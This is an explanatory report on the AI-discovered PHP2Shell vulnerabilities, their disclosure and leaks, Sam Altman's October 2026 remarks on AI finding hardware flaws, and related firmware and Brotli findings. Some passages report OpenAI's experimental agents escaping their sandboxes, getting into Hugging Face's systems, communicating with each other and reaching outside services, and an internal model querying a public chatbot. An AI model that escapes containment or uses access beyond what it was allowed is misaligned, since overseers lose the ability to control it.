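From 11 August the repair was the top priority for everyone at the Foundation who worked on security. It was difficult because the faulty pattern could appear in many parts of PHP, and missing one might have caused a second emergency. The code also handles memory and errors in nearly every request to a PHP site, so a careless change could have slowed websites down or broken the add-ons they relied on.

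PHP's developers can't send a patch straight to their users the way a browser maker can. The PHP project publishes source code, but most people install PHP from somebody else, such as the makers of a Linux system like Debian, Ubuntu or Red Hat, or a library of ready-made software packages. Each of these suppliers had to prepare its own version of the fix, and then those who build further packages on top of these versions had to update too.

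The group that knew about the flaws therefore had to grow. OpenAI and Wiz contacted large cloud companies where the PHP team knew nobody. The team also worked with companies that run web application firewalls, which block apparent attacks before they reach a website. These companies could protect sites whose owners were slow to update. Wiz thanks Amazon's cloud business, Google, Microsoft, Akamai, Cloudflare and several others.

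OpenAI says it led this coalition over the two months, while PHP's maintainers led the fixes and the release. The Foundation stresses that it could put several people on the problem full time, eventually through weekends and around the clock, because it already paid their salaries. In the interview with Barnes, Dusch asked companies that earn a lot from PHP to give back a small part of those earnings.

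### The leak and the patches

The plan to publish the flaws and the patches together on 22 October held until 20 October. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the two catalogue numbers began circulating on forums and social media at about 15:00 UTC that day, with the wrong release time and a severity score of 10.0 instead of 9.2. *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) puts the leak one day before the scheduled disclosure, which matches the revised date rather than the original one.

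PHP's developers responded by bringing the release forward to 21 October. They waited until then because suppliers were still packaging the patches, and many users would have had no easy way to install them sooner. On the evening of 20 October, the developers told users in an urgent notice to get ready.

Further mistakes then helped attackers. Recorded Future's *PHP2Shell Exploitation* (2026) reports a leak of technical details before the release, while Constantin writes that none had leaked at first. Both can be right, because other leaks followed the early one. At around 20:00 UTC on 20 October, Calif mistakenly published a video of its exploit working against real targets. It deleted the video, but copies had already spread.

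The supplier Chainguard also released its patched packages more than six hours before the agreed time. Dusch told Barnes that people can now turn a patch, or even the finished program built from it, into an exploit much faster. Anyone who studied Chainguard's packages had a head start of several hours on most of the world's PHP sites.

On 21 October the PHP project released versions 8.5.12, 8.4.27, 8.3.36 and 8.2.35, one for each branch it still supported. According to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), people who run servers spent the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the right package and how to confirm it was installed.

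Sites on older versions were worse off, because the PHP project no longer updates version 8.1 or earlier. Webb (2026), in *PHP Core RCE Zero Day CVE-2026-109618/109619 Critical Fix*, estimated that about 884,000 hosts ran unsupported versions and would get "no fix at all". But PHP's team had helped to coordinate fixes for versions it no longer supports, so some of these hosts could be safe if their suppliers provided a fix and their owners installed it.

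Krebs reported on 21 October that Cloudflare had turned on firewall rules against the attacks at 3:02 a.m. UTC. The rules gave some protection to sites that had not yet updated, but only if those sites sent their traffic through Cloudflare.

OpenAI used the experience to draw up a general five-stage plan for handling flaws that AI finds. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes the plan, in which a project's maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first. This would settle who is in charge, but it would not have prevented the October breaches, since Calif and Chainguard were both supposed to know about the flaws.

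### Official warnings and sites taken offline

Dozens of government agencies, including those of the European Union and Germany, issued urgent warnings on the night of 20 October and the following morning, according to *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities* (Greig, 2026). India's computer emergency agency, CERT-In, also issued a critical alert.

An EU agency warned that websites might have to go offline while PHP prepared the patches, according to a Reuters report that Krebs cites. For a few hours this was sensible advice for a site with sensitive data and no firewall, because the public knew the flaws existed, a video of the attack was circulating, and PHP had not yet released the official fix.

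Many site owners chose to take their websites offline. Greig put the number of sites in the hundreds. Krebs, again citing Reuters, wrote that they included government sites in Europe and elsewhere, and Kanchwala (2026), in *PHP Security Vulnerabilities Explained*, also listed public broadcasters.

These outages are the best-documented harm from the flaws. Owners took their own sites offline because they feared that attackers would take control of them, so an outage on 21 October is not evidence of a break-in. The hundreds of sites affected were a tiny part of the web that runs on PHP, but they included services that people needed.

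### Whether attacks succeeded

Reports from the first days seem to contradict each other. Krebs wrote on 21 October that attackers were already exploiting the flaws and that Cloudflare had detected some of the attacks. On the same day Jake Knott, head of threat intelligence at the security company watchTowr, told Greig that "nobody has been successful to date", though Knott did not expect this to last.

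Much of the contradiction comes from the word "exploitation". Security companies often use it for any attempt to attack a flaw, including failed ones. Knott also used it this way, saying that watchTowr was seeing exploitation by people with tools they had built with AI. Krebs's report and Knott's statement are compatible if the attackers were trying and failing. At 7 p.m. UTC that day, Recorded Future wrote that the available reports did not establish how many attacks had succeeded or confirm that anyone had been compromised.

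Attempts to exploit the flaw began before the leak. InfoQ reported that Amazon recorded one on 17 October, four days before the patches. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, gives the same date and says that mass activity started soon after the patches came out. The early attempt suggests that word of the flaw had already got out or that somebody else had found it, though someone involved in the repair may have been running a test.

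The early attempt slightly weakens OpenAI's claim, reported in *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026), that frontier AI found the flaws before attackers did. The known dates are consistent with the claim, since Calif's report came more than two months before the first recorded attack. But an attacker who used the flaws quietly before then might not appear in any records.

Some of the alarm in the first days came from exploits that did not work on standard PHP. Dusch checked several that people were showing off on social media and found that they succeeded only against a specially altered copy. Recorded Future also found that the available tools varied in effectiveness and that not all of them were related to the real flaws.

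*PHP releases emergency fixes* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that by 22 October some very large websites were saying hackers had targeted them, though this does not mean the attacks succeeded. The first successful attack on public record came a few days later, against a honeypot, a machine that researchers leave exposed to watch what attackers do. *PHP2Shell security flaws now sucessfully exploited in the wild* (Red Code, 2026) reported on 26 October that the researcher Adel Karimi had recorded it, and that his honeypot was running the last vulnerable release of one of PHP's supported branches.

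The next day *PHP2Shell* (Shriki, Dorfman and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from Wiz, reported that Wiz had seen a limited number of attempts and that none had succeeded. This covers only the systems and decoys that Wiz monitors, so it does not rule out what Karimi saw. Wiz also knew of no public exploit that would work from start to finish against any target an attacker chose, but some of its partners had shown it private exploits that worked on a variety of targets.

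By late October, attackers had shown that they could use the flaws, but there was little sign of damage to real websites. Alspach (2026) pointed out in *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* that watchTowr had not said who the attackers were or how many organisations they had broken into. The true number of organisations affected could be higher than these reports suggest, because a monitoring company sees only part of the web and a careful intruder may stay hidden for months.

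That makes some descriptions of PHP2Shell hard to judge. OpenAI called it one of the most impactful security issues in recent memory. Tzadik and colleagues ranked the flaws among the most severe "arguably in software history" and compared the case with Heartbleed (2014) and Log4Shell (2021), two flaws in software that many other programs used. The comparison is fair for possible reach but not for the damage recorded up to late October. The main reason may be that so many companies had prepared for the release, and the difficulty of the attack probably also helped limit the damage.

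### The flaws that followed

On 23 October PHP published an advisory about another related flaw, which most of the press reported on 26 October, in sharply different tones. *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* (Fadilpašić, 2026) noted that the flaw could also lead to remote code execution. But *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix* (Constantin, 2026) quoted the PHP Foundation as saying that it needed "a very unlikely combination" of settings, and Dusch considered it minor compared with the first two.

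PHP postponed the fix until its next routine release and advised users to turn off one feature in the meantime. The 21 October advisory had already listed that step as a temporary measure, so anyone who had followed it had nothing more to do. "Major" describes what an attacker could achieve if an attack succeeded, while Dusch was talking about how rarely an attack would succeed.

The November release was more serious. Bar (2026) reports in *phpAfterShell and Critical PHP RCE Vulnerabilities* that PHP fixed 17 vulnerabilities across all four supported branches on 19 November. Seven scored 9.2, the same as the October pair, and could let an attacker with no account run commands on a server. The security company depthfirst had reported one of the seven, which became known as phpAfterShell.

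Wiz had written in October that PHP's patch fixed the problem at its core and eliminated all variants. In Wiz's report on the November release, Bar warned that the measures people had taken in October did not protect against all of the new flaws, so even site owners who had taken every measure had to update again four weeks later. As of 19 November, Wiz had not seen any attacks using the new flaws, and Bar knew of no public reports of any.

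## What Altman said in October 2026 and how the press tied it to PHP

On 23 October 2026, two days after PHP's developers released their patches, news sites began reporting on a talk Sam Altman had given at the Stanford Graduate School of Business. He said he didn't know a dramatic enough word for the cybersecurity problem ahead. He also mentioned hardware as one of the places where AI models would find flaws nobody had planned for.

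The reports present Altman's hardware remark as a prediction. They do not quote him as saying that a model had already found a hardware flaw, and they give no example from him of what one would look like. The link with PHP came mainly from the timing and from one Spanish article.

### The Stanford talk

Parolari's *Sam Altman, CEO de OpenAI, lanza una advertencia inquietante sobre el futuro* (2026), in Gizmodo's Spanish edition, says the talk was part of View From The Top, a series run by the business school. Altman spoke to graduate students, and a video of the talk is on YouTube. RT en Español's *Ni siquiera sé qué palabra lo describe* (2026) links to a point 19 minutes into the video and says Altman was answering a question about the "potential risks" of AI. Neither RT nor the English-language reports in Gizmodo and EconoTimes name the person who asked it.

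It is unclear whether Altman spoke before or after the PHP flaws became public. RT dates the interview to 22 October. The flaws' catalogue numbers had leaked on 20 October, and governments and organisations around the world began scrambling to fix their websites the next day (Jacobson, 2026, *How an OpenAI model exposed a flaw*). If RT's date is right, Altman spoke during the emergency.

But 22 October could also be the day the video went online. The Spanish technology site Xataka had an article about it by 13:02 UTC on 23 October, early morning in California. If Altman spoke on the 22nd, the school must have published the recording within about a day, which is possible but quick.

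Some of what he said also fits an earlier date better. His main example was the alarm over Claude Mythos Preview in April, and he was surprised at how little attention the security problem was getting. That would be an odd complaint the day after dozens of government agencies issued urgent warnings about PHP, unless he meant attention to flaws that models would find later.

Even if the recording was made earlier, Altman could have had the PHP case in mind but been unable to mention it. OpenAI had reported the weakness privately on 11 August and spent two months helping to coordinate the response.

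### The remark about hardware

RT gives the fullest version of the hardware remark, in Spanish. In it, Altman said he expected models to keep improving and to be able to find crazy bugs outside the "normal threat model" of what people think a hacker can do. He also mentioned wild things "at the hardware level" and ended with the equivalent of "whatever". The Spanish for "crazy bugs" is *errores de locos*, which could equally be a translation of "insane bugs", so his original adjective is uncertain.

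Altman very probably did make the remark about hardware, roughly as RT translated it. RT is a Russian state outlet, and a single translation from it would normally be weak evidence of an American executive's wording, but much of this one can be checked. *Sam Altman* (Dellinger, 2026), a Gizmodo article, quotes several of the same sentences in English, and RT's Spanish follows them closely. EconoTimes separately reported that Altman had said models could find hardware weaknesses.

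The tense matters more than the adjective because it shows whether Altman was announcing discoveries or predicting them. RT's future tense comes from its own introduction, which says models "will be able to", while Altman's quoted words begin with "find". But EconoTimes and Parolari also understood him to be talking about the future. EconoTimes wrote that models "could" find hardware weaknesses, and Parolari wrote that advanced models might "soon" identify and exploit flaws that specialists don't usually consider.

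Altman's words just before the remark support that reading. He complained that people had mistaken the flaws found in the spring for all the flaws that models would ever find, then gave hardware as an example of what they were leaving out.

Altman did not name a chip, device or manufacturer, or say how many flaws there were or how severe. He also did not say which model might find them, or when. His closing "whatever" suggests that hardware was a passing example in an argument about security in general. Headlines that put hardware first, as EconoTimes did, give it more weight than he did in the talk.

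"At the hardware level" is also ambiguous. If Altman was including firmware, his prediction had already come true, because Anthropic had reported firmware flaws in smartphones six months earlier, in April. If he meant mistakes in a processor's circuits, he was predicting something much more serious.

The phrase "threat model" is more informative. It means the set of attacks that a system's designers expect and plan for. A company that runs a website might plan for stolen passwords and bugs in its own programs, but it usually assumes that the processor keeps one program's data away from another. Meltdown showed in 2018 that this assumption could be wrong. Flaws of this kind are dangerous partly because nobody has built a defence against them or is watching for them. People found Meltdown without the AI models of 2026, so the flaws Altman described would be of a known kind, though AI would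 have found them and there might be more of them.

Parolari reports that Altman also questioned how far anyone should trust a sandbox, an isolated environment where a program can run without free access to the rest of a system. AI companies use sandboxes to test models that might do damage. This worry is closely related to the one about hardware because many sandboxes run on the same physical machine as other work and depend on the processor to keep the two apart. Zenbleed let one program read data across that kind of boundary. A model that found such a flaw in the machine it was running on might be able to see data outside its sandbox even if the sandbox's own software had no mistakes.

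### "A dramatic enough word"

Dellinger quotes Altman as saying of cybersecurity as a whole, "I don't even know a dramatic enough word to use", a line that gave several articles their headlines. Hardware flaws were at most a part of what he was describing. Altman went on to say that organisational leaders, countries and individuals had still not taken the coming problem seriously.

Altman was specific about who had failed to respond, but not about the problem. He did not describe a kind of attack, identify likely victims or set a date, so his claim cannot be checked the way his April warning can. In April he said that a "world-shaking" cyberattack was possible within 12 months, and readers can check in April 2027 whether one happened.

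Altman's tone had changed since early September, when he told Axios that he did not want to go "too doomer". The reports give no reason for this. He may have learned something alarming in those seven weeks, such as how the work on PHP was going or what OpenAI's unreleased models could do, or he may just have been talking more loosely to a room of students.

### Leaders who had "moved on"

Altman explained the lack of attention by saying that most organisational leaders had "somewhat moved on" after the alarm over Mythos while the models "kept going". He said people had patched some bugs but "didn't really intuit the exponential", meaning that models were improving at an accelerating rate. If so, the flaws a model found in April are a poor guide to what its successors will find, and an organisation that fixed only those flaws had misunderstood the problem.

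By RT's account, Altman was blaming only the people in charge of the organisations, who had turned to other things while computer security staff were still worried. This distinction is believable, because a chief executive has many concerns besides security. But Altman offered no survey or named case to support his use of "most".

In the Xataka article *Sam Altman*, Andrés (2026) adds that Mythos found 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in less than a month. The figure appears in the middle of a passage about Altman's remarks, so a reader could easily attribute it to him. But Andrés links it to a separate news report about Anthropic's programme, and the other articles don't quote Altman giving this figure.

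The companies that signed the August letter or helped prepare for the PHP release had not lost interest since April. But most of them make software or run large parts of the internet. Altman's complaint seems fairer for the much larger number of organisations that only use software. Many owners of servers with outdated versions of PHP were probably behind with updates long before Mythos became known, so "moved on" may give them too much credit, because it implies that they had once paid attention.

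### How the reports brought in PHP

The reports of the talk chose different parts of it and compared them with different events.

| Report | Date | The problem ahead, as it presents Altman's view | Events it connects with the remarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrés (Xataka) | 23 October | Attacks that will make recent ones look like child's play | The PHP flaws, OpenAI's rogue agents, Mythos |
| Dellinger (Gizmodo) | 23 October | More bugs than anyone can patch | Mythos, the Hugging Face break-in |
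| RT en Español | 24 October | Bugs outside the normal threat model, including hardware | Mythos |
| EconoTimes | 25 October | Hardware weaknesses for which patches may not be enough | Mythos |
| Parolari (Gizmodo en Español) | 26 October | Flaws outside the scenarios that specialists usually consider | OpenAI's agents escaping their restrictions |

Andrés made the connection with PHP most directly. His article opens with security chiefs still recovering from the threat to PHP systems, then says Altman added to their worries by saying that the last few days were child's play compared with what is coming. Andrés used PHP as background and to give a sense of scale, and did not present it as proof that AI can find hardware flaws.

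The article paraphrases this comparison rather than quoting Altman. Its summary has a weaker version, in which AI agents could turn "current cyberattacks" into child's play, with no mention of the last few days. Dellinger, RT and EconoTimes quote nothing similar from the talk. Andrés was most likely putting Altman's general warning into terms his readers would recognise that week. If Altman did refer to the last few days, he made the link with PHP himself and must have spoken after the flaws became public.

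RT, Dellinger and EconoTimes don't mention PHP. RT and EconoTimes are the two that report the hardware remark explicitly, so their readers would have had to connect it to PHP from other news.

On 21 October, Sabin reported the PHP discovery as the work of AI. Two days later, about two hours after Dellinger's article on the Stanford talk appeared, Fortune published Jacobson's explanation of the PHP flaws, which had drawn an urgent warning from the US National Security Agency. Fortune's headline credited an OpenAI model with exposing the flaw, and the picture at the top showed Altman. Anyone following the news that day could have read that OpenAI's technology had found a security flaw affecting most of the web, and that OpenAI's chief executive expected much worse. Both statements were accurate, but together they suggest that PHP was an early case of what he predicted at Stanford. The published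 quotations from the talk don't include that claim.

Parolari's example was OpenAI's own agents, which carried out about 17,600 actions during internal security tests between 9 and 13 July and got into parts of Hugging Face's systems. Parolari also pointed to an update published on 23 October, in which OpenAI acknowledged that experimental agents had found new ways to get past its barriers, communicate with each other and reach outside services. These cases fit Altman's doubts about sandboxes better than PHP does, because they involve models escaping environments meant to contain them. Parolari wrote that they don't prove AI is impossible to control.

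### What Altman said about PHP elsewhere

Altman did discuss PHP in public that month, in a separate conversation with John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe. Collison's podcast published the conversation on 29 October, and *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, 2026) has the transcript. Collison asked about "PHP week" and why it had taken so long to find the bugs. Altman asked whether he meant "the 20 years" or the last few months. He then began his explanation by saying that people had known for a while that the models were getting good at finding vulnerabilities, and that the models were still improving.

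Altman connected PHP with the general trend he had described at Stanford, treating it as a result of models getting better at finding vulnerabilities. That is a reasonable description, although people had chosen the target and noticed the weakness first. Hardware flaws do not appear in the episode's summary or chapter list. The summary does describe sandboxing "superhuman models" as an unsolved problem, a worry that also came up at Stanford.

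An Israeli report of 28 October seems to quote remarks from yet another occasion. *סם אלטמן* (הטוני, 2026) quotes Altman in Hebrew as shocked by how many vulnerabilities AI systems were discovering. He says the only way through is to find and fix all these problems, which will take an enormous effort. None of this matches the quotations from Stanford, where he said he no longer believed it would be possible just to patch every bug, and it would be strange for him to have said both in one conversation. The two statements don't flatly contradict each other, since someone can think patching is necessary and still doubt that it will be enough. But they would leave an audience with very different ideas of what to do.

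The Israeli quotation is also in the present tense. Altman was shocked by flaws that AI was already finding, but he was talking about vulnerabilities in general. At Stanford he spoke of hardware, but as something still to come. Someone who had seen both reports could easily merge them into a claim that AI was already finding shocking flaws in hardware, which is much stronger than either report supports.

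### What a software flaw can show about hardware

PHP's source code is public, so a model can read all of it. Calif could also install PHP on its own machines and try one attack after another at no risk to anyone. Success under those conditions is good evidence that a model can find and exploit flaws in other software of the same kind.

Processor makers usually keep their designs secret, and an outsider can't read a chip like a program. Researchers mostly have to run code on the chip and infer from its behaviour what is happening inside. A model that is excellent at reading code might be no better at this than existing tools.

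AI might also be very good at finding flaws in processors. Tavis Ormandy, who didn't work at AMD, found Zenbleed by fuzzing, and Trail of Bits had used models to set up fuzzing for software much faster than usual. If models can do the same for processors, Altman's prediction could come true fairly soon. To confirm that it already has, someone would need to describe a flaw in a particular chip and explain what the model did to find it.

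The PHP case gives the hardware claim some indirect support. It should persuade anyone who doubted that AI could find serious flaws in widely used software that experts had already checked. It should also make them slightly more willing to believe that models will find flaws in chips, because some of the same abilities help with both, such as combining several small weaknesses and getting through long, tedious work. Even one well-documented hardware flaw would be far stronger evidence.

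PHP better illustrates what Altman said about threat models. The weakness had seemed less urgent to PHP's developers because there was no practical attack, until researchers working with AI produced one. The developers' assumptions about what a hacker could do had become outdated, and something similar could happen to a chip maker that has judged a known weakness too hard to exploit.

The PHP case is less useful as a guide to how bad a hardware flaw would be. Some owners took their websites offline even though a fix was only hours away, and a flaw that could not be fixed would leave them with that choice for much longer. But attackers could reach PHP sites over the internet, while Zenbleed, Meltdown and checkm8 did not give them that access on their own. A permanent flaw can therefore be less urgent than PHP2Shell was.

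### Gizmodo's criticism

Dellinger's article is mostly an attack on Altman's right to complain. Its subheading, "We're all trying to find the guy who did this", is a joke about a culprit who joins the search for himself. Dellinger argued that Altman was scolding organisations for not taking AI seriously enough when he was one of the people most responsible for advancing the technology.

He suggested that Altman may have undersold the danger himself, because being frank about it could have led to a serious effort to slow or stop AI development while OpenAI was preparing to go public. This is speculation about motive, and Altman's public statements only partly support it, since his warnings since January hardly played the danger down.

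Dellinger doesn't mention a better example of inconsistency. In the spring, Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing over Mythos, but in October he criticised other leaders for losing interest once the alarm over Mythos had passed. The two remarks are compatible, since Anthropic could have exaggerated a real problem for commercial reasons. But an executive who heard the head of a leading AI company make the first remark would have had some excuse for paying less attention afterwards.

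Dellinger's stronger evidence is about how OpenAI ran its own tests. The company had urged the industry to adopt chain-of-thought monitoring, or checking the reasoning a model writes down as it works, but according to Dellinger, it had not done this in its own training sessions. He also cites an investigation by METR, an AI safety nonprofit. OpenAI had learned before the attack on Hugging Face that its agents had escaped their sandbox, and it patched the hole they had used. The agents then got out another way.

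This is a fair criticism of OpenAI, which had more warning than most of the organisations Altman was blaming. It also supports what he said. OpenAI found and fixed a flaw but was still not safe, because its own models could find another. Altman had accused other leaders of making the same mistake after Mythos.

Altman proposed using the same AI technology as a new kind of "defense shield". Dellinger compared this to an arms dealer selling to both sides. The comparison is partly unfair, since OpenAI had begun limiting its strongest security capabilities to defenders it trusted. But the company stands to gain if every organisation decides it needs AI to protect itself from AI, and that is relevant when judging Altman's recommendation. AppleInsider had made much the same complaint in August about the open letter OpenAI signed.

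Dellinger's article includes no reply from Altman or OpenAI. On the same day, 23 October, OpenAI published an update on how it isolates its models. The update was not written as an answer to Gizmodo, but it addresses part of the criticism, because OpenAI admits in it that its barriers had failed again. It does not address whether Altman should be lecturing others about complacency.

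## Public evidence by December 2026 that AI finds hardware flaws

Six weeks after the first reports of Altman's talk, there was one well-documented public case of AI models finding a serious flaw below the operating system. Google and Anthropic had each found the flaw, which was in firmware code that most server makers use. A search of public reports up to 5 December 2026 found no case of an AI model finding a mistake in a processor's circuits, and no hardware flaw that OpenAI had named to support Altman's claim.

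Whether the public evidence supports Altman's claim depends on whether firmware counts as hardware. If it does, an AI system had found a critical hardware-level flaw about five months before he spoke.

### The firmware flaw that Google and Anthropic found

UEFI firmware, the modern successor to the BIOS, is the first program to run when a computer is switched on. Most hardware makers build theirs from EDK II, open-source code that the TianoCore project maintains. The flaw, CVE-2026-97631, is in the part of EDK II that lets a machine load its operating system over a network instead of from its own disk. Companies routinely do this when they set up many servers at once, according to The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026). MadRobot's *An unreleased Anthropic AI found an 18-year-old hole in the firmware* (2026) notes that many servers try to boot from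 the network first every time they power on.

TianoCore published its advisory on 22 October and rated the flaw 9.5 out of 10. An attacker needs no password and no program already running on the machine, which makes the flaw easier to reach than Zenbleed or Meltdown. But the attacker must be able to contact the machine over the network during the short time it is starting up this way. An attacker who can do that can crash the machine and stop it from starting. Running code on it is harder, because the attacker also has to know its firmware version.

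Someone who exploits the flaw gains control before the operating system loads, when most security programs aren't yet running. Google's researchers used the flaw in a laboratory to get past Secure Boot, a check meant to stop a computer from starting software without a valid digital signature. Secure Boot was still on, but the machine started an unsigned operating system "without complaint", as Google engineer Dan Holmes-Mitra put it.

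The two companies went about the work differently.

| | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| When it found the flaw | May 2026 | Early September 2026 |
| AI system | A code review system built on its Gemini models | An unreleased research model |
| What the AI did | Found the flaw, after automatic steps that cross-checked suspected flaws, removed duplicates and tested whether an attacker could reach them | Found the flaw from the code alone, then wrote a fix, tests, patches for older versions and rules for detecting attacks |
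| What people did | Built the demonstration against Secure Boot | Checked the model's work before sending the fix to the maintainers |
| When it published its account | Last week of November | 30 November |

The two finds are better evidence together than either is alone. The flaw was still secret in September, so Anthropic's model is very unlikely to have had information about it, and the companies used different models and tools. MadRobot says the companies found the flaw at about the same time, but the dates in The Hacker News are at least three months apart.

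Google's automatic checks also suggest that its models report many suspected flaws that would waste an engineer's time, and a single success can't show how often the models are wrong.

The mistake dates from April 2008. News reports in October gave its age as 16 years because they counted from November 2010, when new code carried it into the part that handles IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses. Since 2008, maintainers had revised the faulty code four times, security auditors had reviewed it and fuzzing projects had tested it, but the mistake remained, according to Anthropic, as reported by Faisal (2026) in *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware*.

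In January 2024 researchers had disclosed nine other flaws, known as PixieFail, in the same package of networking code. That should have made it an obvious place to look for more. But the package had had no designated maintainer since mid-2023, and in February 2026 TianoCore ranked it the most urgent of its unmaintained packages. The models therefore deserve some of the credit for the discovery, which a shortage of people had helped to delay.

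TianoCore's developers added the fix to EDK II on 15 October, a week before the advisory. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Google and Anthropic AI models find 18-year-old EDK II flaw* (2026), the server maker HPE lists corrected firmware dated 11 to 13 November. Anthropic warned in *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) that the fix could take months to reach machines in use. By 2 December there were no reports of real attacks, although three public code repositories reportedly contained exploits, according to ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026).

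EDK II's source code is public, which makes it more like PHP than like a processor for the purpose of judging Altman's remark. The case is good evidence that models can find flaws in the code a computer runs before its operating system starts, including flaws that people and fuzzing have missed. It is much weaker evidence that models can find flaws in a processor's circuits.

It also does not fit well with his phrase about bugs outside the "normal threat model", because after PixieFail the people responsible for server firmware had good reason to expect more flaws in this code.

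### Who gets the credit for processor flaws

Researchers disclosed several new flaws in processors and their firmware in 2026. In the cases below, the public credit went to people.

The broadest attack was Branch Target Reuse, a new version of Spectre from the research group VUSec. It can leak data on Intel, AMD and Arm processors, according to *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks* (Kovacs, 2026). The attack targets software that translates programs into processor instructions while they run. Web browsers and many programming languages depend on this kind of software.

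Another concerned a protection that Linux uses on AMD processors against an earlier flaw. Daniël Trujillo of MIT showed that the protection could fail on Zen 1 and Zen 2 chips and suggested that Zen 3 and Zen 4 might have the same problem. In *Safe RET Interrupt Vulnerability* (2026), published on 6 August, AMD said the fault appeared to lie in Linux's software implementation of the protection.

In April, AMD announced a Spectre-type weakness in its Zen processors. It credited the discovery to a doctoral student and a professor in South Korea, who had reported the flaw through the company's bug bounty programme.

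Two further cases were in firmware:

- AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a flaw in the firmware behind the feature that keeps a cloud customer's data private. AMD thanked Muyan Shen for the report. Its corrected firmware for recent server chips is dated November and December 2025, and the last of the embedded chips got theirs in April 2026.
- Positive Technologies, a security company, credited Timofey Duditsky with a flaw in the firmware of motherboards for AMD processors. It affected the code that manages the processor's most privileged mode and scored 7.1, which is high. AMD corrected it in four lines of chips.

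These five cases, mostly from one manufacturer, can't show what share of processor research involves AI. Credits are also a poor guide to how somebody found a flaw, because a manufacturer thanks whoever reports it, and the credit would usually look the same whether or not that person had used a model. The PHP Foundation, for example, named Ryan A as the reporter of a flaw that his firm had found with GPT-5.6 Sol. The bulletins therefore can't confirm Altman's claim or rule out that AI was already helping with this work.

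### OpenAI's silence on hardware

OpenAI announced a large set of security findings after the talk, but they were in software. *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues* (Fadilpašić, 2026), published on 5 November, describes the company's work on the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. People were already publicly discussing about a third of the flaws, so the total probably overstates how many were new discoveries. The kernel controls the hardware directly, but its developers can correct it like any other program.

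OpenAI's silence about hardware doesn't refute Altman, because coordinated disclosure can keep a real finding secret for months. For example, Google's system found the EDK II flaw in May, but TianoCore didn't announce it until 22 October, and Google didn't explain the AI's part until late November. Slashdot's *Code-Execution Flaw In UEFI Firmware Threatens Most Servers On Planet Earth* (2026) relayed Ars Technica's warning about the flaw on 27 October, about a month before the public learned how Google and Anthropic had found it.

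When news sites reported Altman's remark, an AI system had already found a critical firmware flaw, but almost nobody outside the repair effort could have known. If OpenAI had found a processor flaw by October and it took as long to repair, the public might not hear of it until spring 2027.

A chip maker might never announce such a finding. Engineers describe a processor's circuits in specialised computer languages before a factory makes the chip, so a manufacturer could have a model read the design, much as Anthropic's model read EDK II. If the model found a mistake before production, the engineers would correct it, and it would not need a CVE number because no vulnerable product would exist.

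Secrecy doesn't fully explain the lack of public evidence, because a laboratory can announce that it has found something without revealing what it is. Anthropic did this in April when it published hashes of reports on unpatched flaws, and Anthropic and OpenAI did it together in December with their findings about cryptography. OpenAI made no similar announcement about hardware. It may have kept quiet because even a vague announcement can send other people looking for the flaw, but the lack of an announcement is a slight reason to think that Altman was talking about what he expected models to find.

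### The Brotli flaw

One of OpenAI's clearest contributions that autumn was in ordinary software. It concerned CVE-2026-111497, a flaw in Google's free code library for Brotli, a data compression method that much of the web uses. The flaw was in the code that unpacks compressed data. An attacker with no account could send specially prepared data to crash a program, read parts of its memory or, in some cases, run commands on the machine.

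The first patches were for Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs on servers, and came out on 21 October, the same day as PHP's. GitHub's advisory scores the flaw 9.2, which is "critical", while the Node.js project rates its own advisory only "high", according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Review Finds Brotli Flaw With CVSS v4.0 Score of 9.2* (2026).

VPNLab.io's *Brotli flaw CVE-2026-111497 hits Node.js, Python and Bun* (2026) credits Khai Tran and Sylvie Mayer of OpenAI Codex Security with reporting the flaw to Node.js. As with the processor flaws, the credit does not show how much of the work a model did.

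According to *Brotli's "harmless" bug just became an RCE affecting half the internet* (BagheeraAltered, 2026), OpenAI found and fixed the bug in February, but nobody marked it as a security problem, so users went without a patched version for eight months. But EconoTimes says that an OpenAI security review uncovered the flaw after an incident on 20 September, when a gap in network filtering let an internal model send questions to a public chatbot. Both accounts can be right if OpenAI treated the bug as an ordinary fault in February and the later review recognised what an attacker could do with it.

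If so, OpenAI underestimated a known bug, much as PHP's developers had. It also means counting the bugs a model finds can be misleading, because somebody still has to recognise which ones matter. In this case, that took longer than finding and fixing the bug.

The Hacker News' *Brotli Decoder Flaw Behind Node.js RCE Also Affects Bun, Python* (2026) reported that the Brotli flaw also affected Bun, Envoy and some Python packages, and that code execution had been shown on one version of Node.js. Each product that contains Brotli needs its own update, according to EconoTimes' *Brotli Flaw Leaves Bundled Software Exposed Until Fixes Ship* (2026).

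According to OpenNET's Russian report *Критическая уязвимость в декодировщике Brotli* (2026), the first exploit ran commands only on non-standard versions in a laboratory, while standard versions crashed. The security company Imperva later recorded an attack on a standard version of Node.js for Linux machines with ARM processors.

OpenNET also lists UEFI firmware among the affected software, so the same bug could be in both a web browser and the code that starts a computer. Someone using the term loosely could call the bug in the firmware a hardware flaw, though few people would call it that in the browser.

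### The cryptography announcement of 5 December

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced findings of a different kind, about the mathematics behind encryption. Encryption usually depends on a problem that, as far as is known, nobody can solve in a reasonable time without the key. A shortcut may expose the data even if the program has no bugs and the chip works correctly.

In *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), the companies said that while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government before the public. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods.

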